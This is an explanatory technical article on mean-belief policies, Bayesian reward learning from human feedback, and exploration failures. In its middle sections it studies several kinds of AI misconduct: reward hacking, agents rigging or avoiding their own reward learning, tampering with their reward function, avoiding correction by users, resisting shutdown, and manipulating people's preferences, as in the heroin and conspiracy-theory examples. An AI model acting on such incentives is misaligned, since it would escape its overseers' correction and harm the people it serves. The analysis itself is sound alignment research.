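# Mean-belief policies and exploration in reward learning

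## Background: learning a reward from feedback and acting on it

In reward learning, a machine learning system infers what people want from their feedback instead of following an objective that a programmer wrote in advance. The system holds a belief, which is a probability distribution over the objectives the person might have, and updates it as feedback comes in. A mean-belief policy is one way to act on this belief. The system averages the possible objectives, weighting each by its probability, and always does what is best under that average. Closely related methods appear in robotics, language-model training, pricing and control engineering.

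Reward learning is a loop in which the learner acts or asks something, a person responds, and the learner updates its belief and uses it to choose the next action or question. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026), the algorithm picks a pair of behaviours from a pool, an annotator labels the better one, and the algorithm updates its distribution over reward models before picking another pair. *CRED* (2026), a method for learning preferences between trajectories, repeats the same cycle for a fixed number of rounds.

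### The trouble with written rewards

A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is. The rule is easy to state for a game, where winning and losing supply the numbers, but elsewhere a written rule tends to leave something out. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat a well-known example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for the act of cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up again, over and over. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collected 26 anecdotes of surprising behaviour by learning systems, many of which satisfied an objective as written but not as intended. They give the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for low visible clutter and might push things under tables or into the wrong cabinets.

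Testing catches only part of this, because designers test in the settings they have thought of. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, point out that a reward can produce the right behaviour in all of those settings but bad behaviour in a new one, such as a new type of terrain. They propose treating the written reward as one more piece of evidence about what the designer wants, and interpreting it based on the settings the designer had in mind.

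People who cannot write a good reward can often still recognise good behaviour. Annotators find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on this. People compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a training algorithm tunes the system to score well on that model while keeping it close to a reference version (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

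### Three kinds of feedback

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that most forms of feedback fit a single description. The person picks an option from a set, and that option scores more or less well under the reward they have in mind. The forms differ mainly in the set of options.

In a demonstration, the person carries out the task, and the options are all the ways they could have done it. Learning a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. In a correction, the person intervenes while the robot is moving, for instance by pushing its arm. The options are all the pushes they could have given, and the learner translates each one into a smoothly altered version of the robot's current motion. In a pairwise comparison, the options are the two behaviours shown.

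A small example from the same work shows how much the options matter. A robot has to cross a grid to a goal, with a rug in the way, and the reward depends on walking on the rug, dirtying it, and reaching the goal. Suppose a person compares a path over the rug with a path around it and prefers the second. In the simplest version, where people never err, the learner can discard every reward function that favours walking on the rug. The comparison gives no evidence about the goal, since both paths end there. A demonstration rules out more, because the person could have gone somewhere else but went to the goal, which counts against any reward function that makes the goal bad.

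A person can also give feedback by doing nothing. On this account, someone who could have switched a robot off but didn't has chosen to let it keep moving rather than stop it. We therefore use "query" broadly, for anything the learner does that draws feedback from a person, whether a question, a pair of answers to compare, or an action the person can correct.

### A model of the person

Because people make mistakes, the learner needs a model of how their choices depend on the reward. The usual one treats them as noisily rational (the technical term is Boltzmann-rational). For a reward function r and an option c from the available set,

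P(c | r) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The number β measures reliability. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the probability concentrates on the best option. With two options and β = 1 the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula, which goes back to a statistics paper of 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

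If the rewards are equal, each answer has a probability of one half. If a is better by 1, the person prefers it 73% of the time, and this rises to 88% for a difference of 2 and 98% for a difference of 4. A single answer can therefore make a reward function less probable but cannot disprove it.

The formula contains only the difference between the two rewards. Liu and colleagues note that adding a constant to every reward leaves every predicted answer unchanged, so comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level of the reward. They also cannot reveal any aspect of the reward on which the compared options never differ, and collecting more answers to the same sort of question does not remove either limit.

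The model also overestimates people, who cannot attend to everything at once. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, describe someone teaching a robot to carry a mug of coffee who pays little attention to how close the mug comes to a human. The demonstrations are good evidence of the teacher's preferences about the laptop on the table but misleading about the human, so a learner that takes them at face value starts with a belief that is partly wrong.

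### Updating the belief

Bayes' rule turns an answer into a new belief:

P(r | answer) ∝ P(answer | r) · P(r).

After each answer, a reward function's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the probability of that answer under that reward function. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir used this rule to derive a distribution over reward functions from an expert's behaviour. Roboticists often write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the distances to a laptop and to the nearest human, so a belief about the reward is a belief about the weights.

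As an example with invented numbers, suppose the coffee robot has two possible routes. Route a stays well clear of the laptop but passes close to a human; route b does the reverse. Only two reward functions are possible. Under the "laptop" function, route a is better by 2, and under the "human" function, route b is better by 1. The robot initially considers the two functions equally likely, and it asks which route the person prefers.

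| Reward function | Probability before | Predicted chance of answer "a" | Probability after "a" | Probability after "b" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Human | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.86 |

For the answer "a", the products are 0.50 × 0.88 = 0.44 and 0.50 × 0.27 = 0.13, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.77 and 0.23. The answer "b" moves the belief further, because that answer is unlikely under the laptop function.

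With realistic reward functions, the exact calculation is often intractable. Merker and colleagues draw samples from the belief and fit a bell curve to them. Zhou and Biyik restrict the belief about a neural network to a small subspace of its parameters. Many systems replace the distribution with a point estimate, which is a single reward function. It may be the mean of the belief, its most probable value, or a maximum-likelihood fit. A maximum-likelihood fit is the reward function that makes the observed answers most probable, ignoring prior beliefs. RLHF usually uses this kind of fit, choosing the reward model that maximises the average of log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer) over the collected comparisons.

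These estimates can lead to different actions. If the coffee robot's belief is 40% laptop and 60% human, route b is better by 1 under the most probable reward function. Under the mean, route a is better by 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, because the difference in reward between the routes is larger under the less probable function.

### From a belief to an action

A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation, an action or a probability for each possible action. The mean-belief policy picks the action with the highest expected reward under the current belief. Starting from even odds, the coffee robot would take route a, whose expected reward is 0.5 higher, and after the answer "b" it would switch routes. When no more feedback is coming, no policy has a higher expected reward than this one, for reasons given in the next section. While feedback is still coming, an action also affects what the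 learner finds out.

"Mean-belief policy" is only a descriptive name, and most of the relevant theory uses other terms. Control theorists use "certainty equivalence" for acting as if the current estimate were the truth. This class is wider than mean-belief policies because it allows any point estimate, not just the mean. *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) studies policies that alternate between estimation and optimisation, and asks whether learning then "takes care of itself". *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) studies a version it calls greedy, or exploitation-only, which uses a least-squares fit to past rewards.

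The other common label for these policies is "myopic". In Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, a seller who is unsure which of two demand curves is correct sets the price that maximises expected profit from the next customer. This "myopic Bayesian policy" is a mean-belief policy in the strict sense, and the seller learns about demand only as a by-product of selling. In robotics, *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) uses "myopic" for the policy that makes no further queries. The estimates and settings differ, but the value of future learning does not affect the choice of action in any of these policies.

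Exploration is choosing an action at least partly for what the decision-maker may learn from it, while exploitation is choosing an action only for its estimated reward. The standard model of the conflict between them is the multi-armed bandit, in which a decision-maker repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") with unknown average payoffs. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) gives clinical trials as an example, where each treatment decision affects a present patient and also yields data for later ones.

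Regret measures the cost of not knowing. It is the total reward lost compared with always acting on the true reward function. In the bandit case, over T rounds,

Regret(T) = Σ δᵢ · E[Nᵢ(T)],

where δᵢ is the gap between the best arm's average payoff and that of arm i, and Nᵢ(T) is the number of times the decision-maker picks arm i. If one treatment cures 60% of patients and another 50%, then giving the weaker one to 100 patients costs ten expected cures. A learner that settles on the weaker treatment for good has linear regret, meaning that its loss grows in proportion to time. Under sublinear regret the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

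A bandit learner sees the payoff of each action it chooses, whereas a reward learner usually sees only a person's response and must infer the payoff from it. The reward learner can therefore lose reward without any direct sign of the loss.

### How much an answer can teach

A query is informative if its possible answers would change the belief by different amounts or in different directions. Information gain puts a number on this. It is the expected reduction in the belief's entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits that equals 1 for an even choice between two hypotheses and 0 for certainty:

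Information gain = H(r) − E[H(r | answer)].

The coffee robot starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. The answer "a" would leave 0.78 bits and the answer "b" 0.58. The average, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 0.70 bits, so the expected reduction in uncertainty from asking the question is about 0.30 bits.

Zhou and Biyik compute the same quantity as H(answer) − E[H(answer | r)], the unpredictability of the answer minus the part that comes from the person's own noise. In the example it is 0.98 − 0.68, again 0.30. This form shows that a question can be hard to answer without being informative. If both reward functions rate two routes as equal, the answer is random and carries no information about which function is correct. The best questions are those for which the candidate reward functions confidently predict different answers. Even then, a single comparison yields at most one bit,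 which is why learning from comparisons can take thousands of them.

An easy question can be just as uninformative. Suppose two routes keep the same distances from the laptop and the human, but the coffee spills along one route, and both reward functions favour the dry route by 4. The answer "dry" then has probability 0.98 under both reward functions, so the belief does not change when the person sincerely and correctly gives that answer.

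### Who decides what evidence arrives?

In some designs, the policy does not affect what evidence is collected about the reward. For example, an engineer can record a pool of behaviours beforehand, and an algorithm can then pick pairs from it for people to judge. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues analyse an apprenticeship with two phases, in which the robot first learns alongside the human and is then deployed alone. Its actions during deployment cannot affect the evidence, because it receives no more.

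But learning and acting often overlap. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which designers run a trained policy and use the resulting trajectories to elicit more feedback. In RLHF, people compare answers that a model generated, and people who correct a robot can correct only the motions it makes. In an assistance game, the setting of *AssistanceZero* (2025), an assistant and a user both pursue a shared reward that the assistant does not initially know.

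In all these cases, the current policy strongly influences which behaviours people see, and therefore what they give feedback on. A mean-belief policy chooses those behaviours using its current belief about the reward, so if that belief is mistaken, the mistake affects what evidence is available to correct it.

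## The case for acting on the mean reward

A mean-belief policy does not depend on how widely the possible reward functions are spread. Once feedback has ended, this does not reduce expected reward, because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward function.

### Why the average is enough

Consider a world with finitely many states, known probabilities of moving between them, and a reward R(s) for being in each state s. A fixed policy π visits each state some expected number of times, w(s), with later visits discounted so that they count for less. The policy's value is

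V(π, R) = Σ w(s)·R(s).

The visit counts depend on the policy and on how the world works, but not on the reward. Averaging over the belief therefore gives

E[V(π, R)] = Σ w(s)·E[R(s)] = V(π, E[R]).

The left side is the policy's expected value given the uncertainty about the reward. The right side is its value if the mean reward were the true one. The two sides are equal for every policy, so the policy that is best for the mean reward also has the highest expected value.

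For example, suppose a policy takes a robot through the kitchen three times and the hallway twice, with no discounting. Under one reward function, a kitchen visit gives a reward of 4 and a hallway visit gives 0, so the policy's total reward is 12. Under another, equally likely function, a kitchen visit gives -1 and a hallway visit gives 3, so the total is 3. The average of the two totals is 7.5. The mean reward is 1.5 for either room, and five visits at 1.5 each also total 7.5.

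In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir considered a learner that has watched an expert and must now act. They proved that acting optimally for the mean reward minimises the expected gap between the value of the learner's policy and the best value achievable under the true reward. The best achievable value does not depend on what the learner does, so minimising the expected gap is the same as maximising expected value. The learner can therefore solve one ordinary planning problem with the mean reward instead of weighing every policy against every possible reward function.

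Their theorem is slightly broader than the proof supports. It covers several ways of combining the gaps in different states, but the proof holds only when they are added. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely. The mean-belief policy loses 10 in one state under the first function and 10 in another state under the second. An alternative policy loses nothing under the first function, but 10 and 11 in the two states under the second. The mean-belief policy has the lower expected total, 10 against 10.5. But if only the largest loss matters, the mean-belief policy's expected loss is 10 and the alternative's is 5.5.

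The result also requires known dynamics, meaning the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) restates it for a learner that knows everything about its environment except the reward. If the visit counts are also uncertain, the mean reward is still enough as long as they are independent of the reward. It can mislead when the two are linked, for instance if the floors where a robot is most likely to slip are also the most expensive to damage.

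The other condition is that no more evidence about the reward will arrive. If a person can still answer questions or make corrections, the robot's later actions depend on that feedback, which depends on the true reward. The visit counts then vary with R, so the proof can no longer treat them as constants.

### Paperclips and staples

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues extended the result to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a kind of assistance game. In their two-phase apprenticeship, the robot receives no more evidence during deployment, so its best policy in that phase is to maximise the mean reward.

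In their example, a robot helps a human make office supplies. The human's preference is a weight θ between 0 and 1, and the reward is θ times the number of paperclips plus (1 − θ) times the number of staples. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 staples, 50 of each item, or 90 paperclips.

| Robot's output | Expected reward at mean weight θ | θ = 1/6 | θ = 1/2 | θ = 0.7 |
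|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 staples | 90(1 − θ) | 75 | 45 | 27 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 paperclips | 90θ | 15 | 45 | 63 |

Mixing beats both 90 paperclips and 90 staples only if the mean weight on paperclips is between 4/9 and 5/9. Below that range the robot makes only staples, and above it only paperclips.

Suppose the robot at first considers all weights equally likely. It knows that the human makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if θ is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. If the human makes two staples, the belief becomes uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6, and the robot makes 90 staples. Acting on the mean loses nothing here because every remaining weight favours staples. If the human makes one of each, the mean is 1/2 and the robot makes a mix of both. That is the best choice on average, but if θ is really 0.65, making 90 paperclips would have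 earned 58.5 instead of 50.

A human who understands how the robot will act has a reason to teach it. Consider a human with θ = 0.49 and a robot that expects her to maximise the immediate reward of her own two items. Two staples earn her 1.02, and one of each item earns her 1. But if she makes two staples, the robot's mean weight falls to 0.25 and it makes 90 staples, worth only 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 and the robot makes a mixed batch worth 50 to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, although a human maximising immediate reward would do so only at exactly 0.5. She has to teach the robot before deployment begins.

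### The mean against the most probable reward

The same robot can lose reward by acting on the mode, the most probable reward function, instead of the mean. Suppose the belief gives θ = 0.5 a probability of 0.6 and θ = 1 a probability of 0.4. A robot that acts on the mode mixes and earns 50. The mean is 0.7, so the mean-belief policy makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 45 with probability 0.6 and 90 with probability 0.4, for an expected 63. If a perfectly informative answer revealed θ before the robot acted, it would earn an average of 66, which is 3 more than the mean-belief policy earns.

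The mean can also favour an action that is not the best under any of the candidate reward functions. If θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the mean-belief policy chooses the mixed batch. A robot that knew which value was correct would choose a specialised batch, but mixing is a good hedge here because it guarantees a reward of 50, while either specialised batch has an expected reward of 45.

Ramachandran and Amir point out that beliefs about rewards typically have several peaks, which makes the mode a poor summary. In their tests on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, their method produced policies with much lower losses than Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm. They also prove that Ng and Russell's algorithm amounts to choosing the mode under a particular prior, if the expert is perfect and its whole policy is known. The experts in the tests were imperfect and their method used a different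 prior, so the tests do not isolate the effect of using the mean instead of the mode.

Expected reward is not always the right goal, though. Bajgar and colleagues argue that it may not be enough where errors are dangerous, and aim instead for a policy that very probably comes within a small margin of the best possible return. During learning, their algorithm uses the action most likely to be optimal in each state. With the belief above, that action would be mixing, which is optimal with probability 0.6. A planner concerned only with the worst case would also mix, because 90 paperclips might be worth only 45. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the whole belief to plan risk-averse behaviour in new environments. The mean alone is not enough for such planning, because it doesn't show how bad the less likely cases are.

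### Putting rewards on a common scale

Averaging also assumes that the numbers in different reward functions are comparable. Craig Boutilier, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, pointed out in 2003 that decisions based on an average over utility functions depend on how each function is represented.

Suppose the person cares only about staples with probability 0.6 and only about paperclips with probability 0.4. On the original scale, 90 staples have an expected reward of 54, a mixed batch 50 and 90 paperclips 36, so the robot makes staples. Now double every number in the paperclip function. A person with that function would still make all the same choices under certainty, but 90 paperclips now have an expected reward of 72, against 70 for the mixed batch and 54 for the staples. The robot switches to paperclips although nobody's ranking of the options has changed. (Adding a constant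 to every option's reward would have no such effect, since it would raise all the averages equally.)

The office-supplies example avoids the problem by making the two weights sum to one. This modelling choice implies that a paperclip matters as much to someone who wants only paperclips as a staple does to someone who wants only staples. The noisily rational model from the previous section sets the scale differently. If β is fixed, larger differences in reward mean more consistent answers, so the learner in effect measures how much people care by how consistently they answer. This measure can be wrong if someone answers erratically because the question is confusing rather than because little is at stake.

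### Uncertainty matters only if it can change

Michael Cohen (2019), in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, argues that a system that is unsure what people want will not necessarily be cautious. If a Bayesian agent does not expect any future observation to change its belief, it acts exactly as if the average of the possible utility functions were its known utility function.

The paperclip robot, for example, may be certain that θ = 0.5, consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, or think that θ is either 0 or 1 with even odds. The mean is 0.5 in all three cases, so once feedback has ended the robot makes 50 of each item, and its behaviour doesn't show how uncertain it is.

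Cohen suggests that people who rely on uncertainty for safety should think instead about expected information gain, which he measures by how far the agent expects its belief to move over the next m steps. An agent that expects to learn more may have a reason to wait or ask before doing something drastic, and that reason disappears when it expects to learn nothing. He adds that the expected gain from following the agent's own policy goes to zero "pretty fast". Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the theorem Cohen cites covers only the limit, not how fast the gain approaches it. Cohen answered that he believed the total gain over all time was finite. That would support a fast decline, although a finite total does not rule out occasional large gains later.

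Shah agreed with the main point, that uncertainty makes a difference only while there is something left to learn. He thought that maximising expected utility would be fine even when nothing was left to learn, if the belief gave the true utility function a reasonable probability and the agent interpreted its evidence correctly. Such an agent would still prevent people from shutting it down, and he called it "aligned but not corrigible". But he doubted that designers could ensure either condition. The proof that the mean is optimal does not help them do so, because it takes the belief as given.

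### Learning processes that an agent can steer

Another argument for acting on the mean applies while feedback is still arriving. A planner that accounts for future learning might find that some actions will lead it to adopt a reward function that is easier to satisfy, which gives it an incentive to influence what it learns.

Stuart Armstrong gave a minimal example in a 2018 post, *Why we want unbiased learning processes*. An agent has two actions, and its choice determines which of two reward functions counts as correct. One action is better under both functions, but it earns a reward of only 1 under the function it makes correct, while the worse action earns 2 under the function it makes correct. An agent that maximises its reward under whichever function ends up correct therefore takes the worse action.

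*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) develops the idea with a child who asks a parent what career to pursue and treats the answer as final. Becoming a banker gives a reward of 10 under the banker reward function, and becoming a doctor gives a reward of 1 under the doctor function. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the reward function by choosing whom to ask. Even if asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both functions, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 from asking the father.

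A learning process is riggable if the agent's policy can change the reward function it expects to end up with. Bayesian learning about a fixed fact does not allow this. In the coffee example, the answer would move the probability of the laptop function from 0.50 to either 0.77 or 0.14. The average of these, weighted by how likely each answer is, is still 0.50, so the robot cannot expect asking to raise or lower the probability.

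This safeguard still allows some manipulation. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent should try to win with that colour. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it will be rewarded if its opponent wins. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the process is not riggable. But the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

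The paper therefore defines a stricter property, calling a process uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter. It suggests using a counterfactual as one way to achieve this. For example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope in an hour's time can write the message itself. It gains nothing by doing so if the instruction refers to what the person would have written had nobody switched the agent on.

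An agent may also avoid learning. Armstrong and colleagues built a small grid with money one square above the agent, a stethoscope one square below, and a parent on each side. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. Until the agent asks a parent, it gives the banker and doctor reward functions equal weight. In one version, both parents would say "doctor", and the agent's model of the environment already includes this. Asking would leave the agent with the function that gives lower rewards, so it goes straight for the money. It values this at 4.9, but the true reward is −0.1.

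### Shah's proposal and the replies

In the comments on *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, Shah gave a less mathematical example. Designers build an agent so that asking a person whether to do something always has a higher reward than doing it without asking. The agent is considering whether to give someone heroin. If it gives the heroin, it will see the person's ecstasy and come to value giving heroin at 5 and asking first at 7. If it asks, the person will say no, and it will come to value giving heroin at −1 and asking first at 1. Asking is better under both reward functions. But an agent that scores each action by the reward function it will hold afterwards scores giving heroin at 5 and asking at 1, so it gives the heroin.

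Shah proposed that the agent choose its action using its current estimate of the reward, or the mean if it has a distribution over rewards, and update that estimate only after seeing the result. Every reward function in the example ranks asking above giving, so their average does too, and the agent asks. The same rule removes the motive in Armstrong's examples. Asking the mother gives 1 less reward than asking the father under any average of the banker and doctor functions, so the child asks the father. In the chess game, the two functions always sum to one, so before the toss their average is one half whatever happens, and the agent gains nothing by swapping them.

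Armstrong replied that the current estimate itself depends on the agent's past actions. This is a fair objection, because an agent can distort its feedback without any motive to do so. If it gives someone heroin for some other reason and then treats their ecstasy as approval, its belief will still be wrong. Shah's rule prevents the agent from planning to distort its feedback, but it doesn't detect or correct distortions that happen anyway. Shah had noted that an agent following the rule might still have a biased learning process, though he thought the agent could be safe anyway.

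*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) studies the formal counterpart of the proposal and shows that it needs a further condition. An agent that evaluates the future with its current reward function may still foresee that an update to that function will change its later behaviour. That change is a loss according to its current reward function, so the agent has a reason to prevent the update. It loses that reason only if it also plans as if its reward function will never change.

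The difference shows up in a grid where an agent should collect diamonds but starts with a reward function that favours rocks. Meeting the user corrects the reward function. An agent that foresees this correction avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that ignores future updates neither avoids the user nor tampers with its reward function, and ends up gathering diamonds. It may waste effort, for example by moving rocks into the goal area and later clearing them out to make room for diamonds. The guarantee also assumes, among other things, that the agent's reward function does not directly affect the world. It could fail if, for example, other people could see the reward function and use it to decide whether to cooperate.

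An agent with no incentive to change its reward function may still have an incentive to change people. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He initially scores each exposure at −100, but exposure turns him into a believer who scores it at +100. If the system plans more than two steps ahead and scores each moment by Bob's reaction at the time, it accepts the initial loss and converts him. A system that sticks to his initial reward function leaves him alone. But if Bob is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, sticking to them means showing him conspiracy theories indefinitely, which keeps him a believer. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Acting on the current mean therefore removes the agent's incentive to influence its own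 belief about the reward, but not its incentive to influence a person whenever the current mean reward favours the result.

### What the proposal gives up

An agent that ignores how its belief will change has no reason to corrupt its feedback, but also no reason to seek it out. In the career grid where both parents would say "doctor", a mean-belief agent goes straight for the money, just like the agent that deliberately avoids asking, because the money is worth 5 and the stethoscope 0.5 under the average of the two reward functions, and a detour to ask a parent only adds moves.

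In some settings steering is not a risk, and there this indifference has only drawbacks. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* also considers agents that treat the person's reward function as fixed but unknown, and the person's feedback as evidence about it. Under assumptions similar to those above, such an agent's only motive regarding the feedback is to make it more informative. In the diamond grid, the agent visits the user as soon as possible if it knows that the user is trustworthy.

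Armstrong and colleagues' grid shows how much reward the mean-belief agent can lose by not learning. Suppose the parents always agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely. An agent that counts what it would learn visits the father first, then collects whichever object is right. After a total movement penalty of 0.3, it earns 9.7 or 0.7, an average of 5.2. The mean-belief agent takes the money at once and earns 9.9 or −0.1, an average of 4.9. It never asks, so its belief is still evenly split when the episode ends.

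## How a mean-belief policy stops producing informative feedback

The mean-belief agent in the career grid never asks a parent, because a detour to ask has no value under its current belief. A learner can also stop learning even when it gets feedback after every action without a detour, because that feedback is mostly about the actions it already favours.

### The stall, step by step

Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses among options, and feedback on one option is no evidence about the others. In each round, it picks the option with the highest mean reward under its current beliefs. A person responds, and the learner uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate for that option alone. If that option's mean is still the highest, the learner picks it again and gets feedback only on that one. It becomes surer of the option's value without finding out whether another would be better.

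*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives an example with three actions, in which a greedy algorithm picks the first because it has the highest expected reward, without considering how uncertain the third action's reward still is. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a few unlucky early results can also make the best action look worse than another, so that the best action is "starved of data" from then on.

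For example, a learner chooses between two options each round. Option A is worth 0.6 a round, and the learner knows this. Option B is either always worth 1 or always worth 0, with equal probability, and a single try reveals which. The mean value of B is 0.5, so the mean-belief policy picks A. Feedback on A gives no information about B, so the mean of B stays at 0.5 and the policy keeps picking A forever, even if B is worth 1.

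| Behaviour over 10 rounds | Total if B is worth 1 | Total if B is worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A every round (mean-belief policy) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| B once, then the better option | 10.0 | 5.4 | 7.7 |
| The better option from the start | 10.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |

Trying B first lowers the expected reward by 0.1 in the first round but raises it by 0.2 in every later round, because half the time the learner earns 1 instead of 0.6. Over T rounds, trying B once and then choosing the better option earns 0.8T − 0.3 on average, compared with 0.6T for always choosing A, so the trial is worthwhile if there are at least two rounds. Trying B has an information gain of one bit, which is all of the learner's uncertainty, while picking A has an information gain of zero.

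This is consistent with the proof in the previous section, which covers only fixed policies. Choosing A for all ten rounds beats choosing B for all ten, by 6.0 to 5.0, but a learner that tries B and then decides which to choose is not following a fixed policy.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes a case in which a greedy algorithm tries each action once, then always chooses the one with the higher average reward, and gets stuck on the worse action with probability 1/4. This would happen, for example, if action 1 always gave a reward of 0.5, while action 2 gave 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. If the first try of action 2 gives 0, its average stays at 0 and the algorithm never tries it again, losing an expected 0.25 per round.

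The same text attributes the failure to partial feedback. If the learner saw the reward of every action in each round, including those it did not take, the greedy approach would work. In the two-option example, such a learner would pick A once, see B's reward for that round, and receive an average total reward of 0.6 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.8. A reward learner that draws its comparisons from a prerecorded pool is closer to this situation than a robot that people can correct only as it moves.

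### Overestimates and underestimates

The policy in the example stalls because its estimate of B is too low when B is good. If the estimate is too high instead, the learner tries B and corrects it. For example, if the learner believes that B is worth 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, the mean is 0.7, so it tries B at once. If B is worth 0, the learner loses 0.6 in that round and goes back to A. A learner that never tries a B worth 1 loses 0.4 in every round, or 4.0 over ten rounds.

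Learners keep sampling options that look good, and the new evidence corrects any overestimate, but they avoid options that look bad, so underestimates persist. Researchers call this asymmetry the hot stove effect, and Denrell (2024) studies it in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*.

Learners can underestimate an option even if they only sample it less after poor results, rather than avoiding it completely. In one of Denrell's examples, payoffs vary around a true mean of zero with a standard deviation of 1. A learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. If the first two samples average 1, the next ten bring the expected overall average down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If they average −1, the one extra sample brings it up only to −0.67. Across all learners, the expected final average is −0.14, and about 59% end up with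 an average below zero.

These learners average what they have seen, whereas a Bayesian learner also allows for the size of the sample. Denrell proves that the Bayesian learner's final belief equals the prior mean on average, so there is no overall bias. But if the prior and the payoffs both follow normal distributions, and the learner samples more when its belief is higher, most learners still end up below the prior mean. Those with a poor start collect little evidence and tend to stay below it, while those with a promising start collect a lot, which brings some of them below it too. A minority with very high beliefs keeps the average at the prior mean. Correct updating does not prevent this asymmetry, because the asymmetry comes from how much evidence the learner collects.

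Denrell's learners see their payoffs, but a reward learner's overestimate is corrected only if a person notices the problem and responds, so some overestimates can persist as well.

### Features that never varied

In most reward-learning systems, the options are related. For example, if the reward is a weighted sum of features, feedback on one action can reveal something about others that share its features. This helps only with features that varied in the feedback. If a feature never varied and the prior treats the weights as independent, the belief about that feature's weight is still the prior.

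Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' work on inverse reward design describes a designer who expects a robot to encounter dirt, grass and target locations, and writes a reward without considering lava. The training environment contains no lava, so every possible weight on lava fits the evidence equally well. Lava covers 5% of the ground in their test environments.

A mean-belief policy would use the prior mean of the lava weight. If this mean is zero, the robot treats lava as neutral ground and drives into it only if the otherwise best route happens to cross it. If the mean is negative, the robot goes around the lava whenever the detour is short enough, so people rarely get to react to it driving into lava. Only a positive mean would make the robot seek out lava, and real lava could destroy the robot before any feedback arrived.

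Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid the lava by planning for the worst case among reward functions sampled from the belief. They acknowledge that a robot planning this way would also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. Worst-case planning is safer than a mean-belief policy but no better at learning about new features, because it deliberately avoids them.

People who design rewards by hand face a similar problem. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes an engineer who writes a reward for a self-driving car using some representative traffic scenarios, and discovers a flaw in it only after eventually coming across a scenario where the car misbehaves. Harder tests do not necessarily reveal such flaws. He and Dragan scored the difficulty of simulated merging scenarios by how close other cars and obstacles were. Some scenarios that scored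 as easy were especially useful for improving the reward, including one where the car crashed on a fairly empty road with two other cars. The highest-scoring scenarios tended to be repetitive and often caused no failure, probably because earlier revisions had already dealt with crowded roads.

### A laptop too far away

Even a person who corrects the robot every time may teach it nothing about a particular feature. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, consider a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee and does not know whether its user minds it passing over a laptop. The robot follows the best path under its current estimate, and the user pushes it towards a better one. It then updates its estimate of the weights:

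new weights = old weights + K × (features of the corrected path − features of the original path),

where the matrix K determines how far a correction moves the estimate.

If the laptop is too far from the path, small corrections do not change the laptop feature, so the robot cannot learn from them whether to avoid the laptop. For example, if the feature measures time spent within 30 cm of the laptop and the robot passes a metre away, a 10 cm push alters the path, but the feature is zero both before and after. In Losey and O'Malley's method, such a correction also does not reduce the robot's uncertainty about the laptop.

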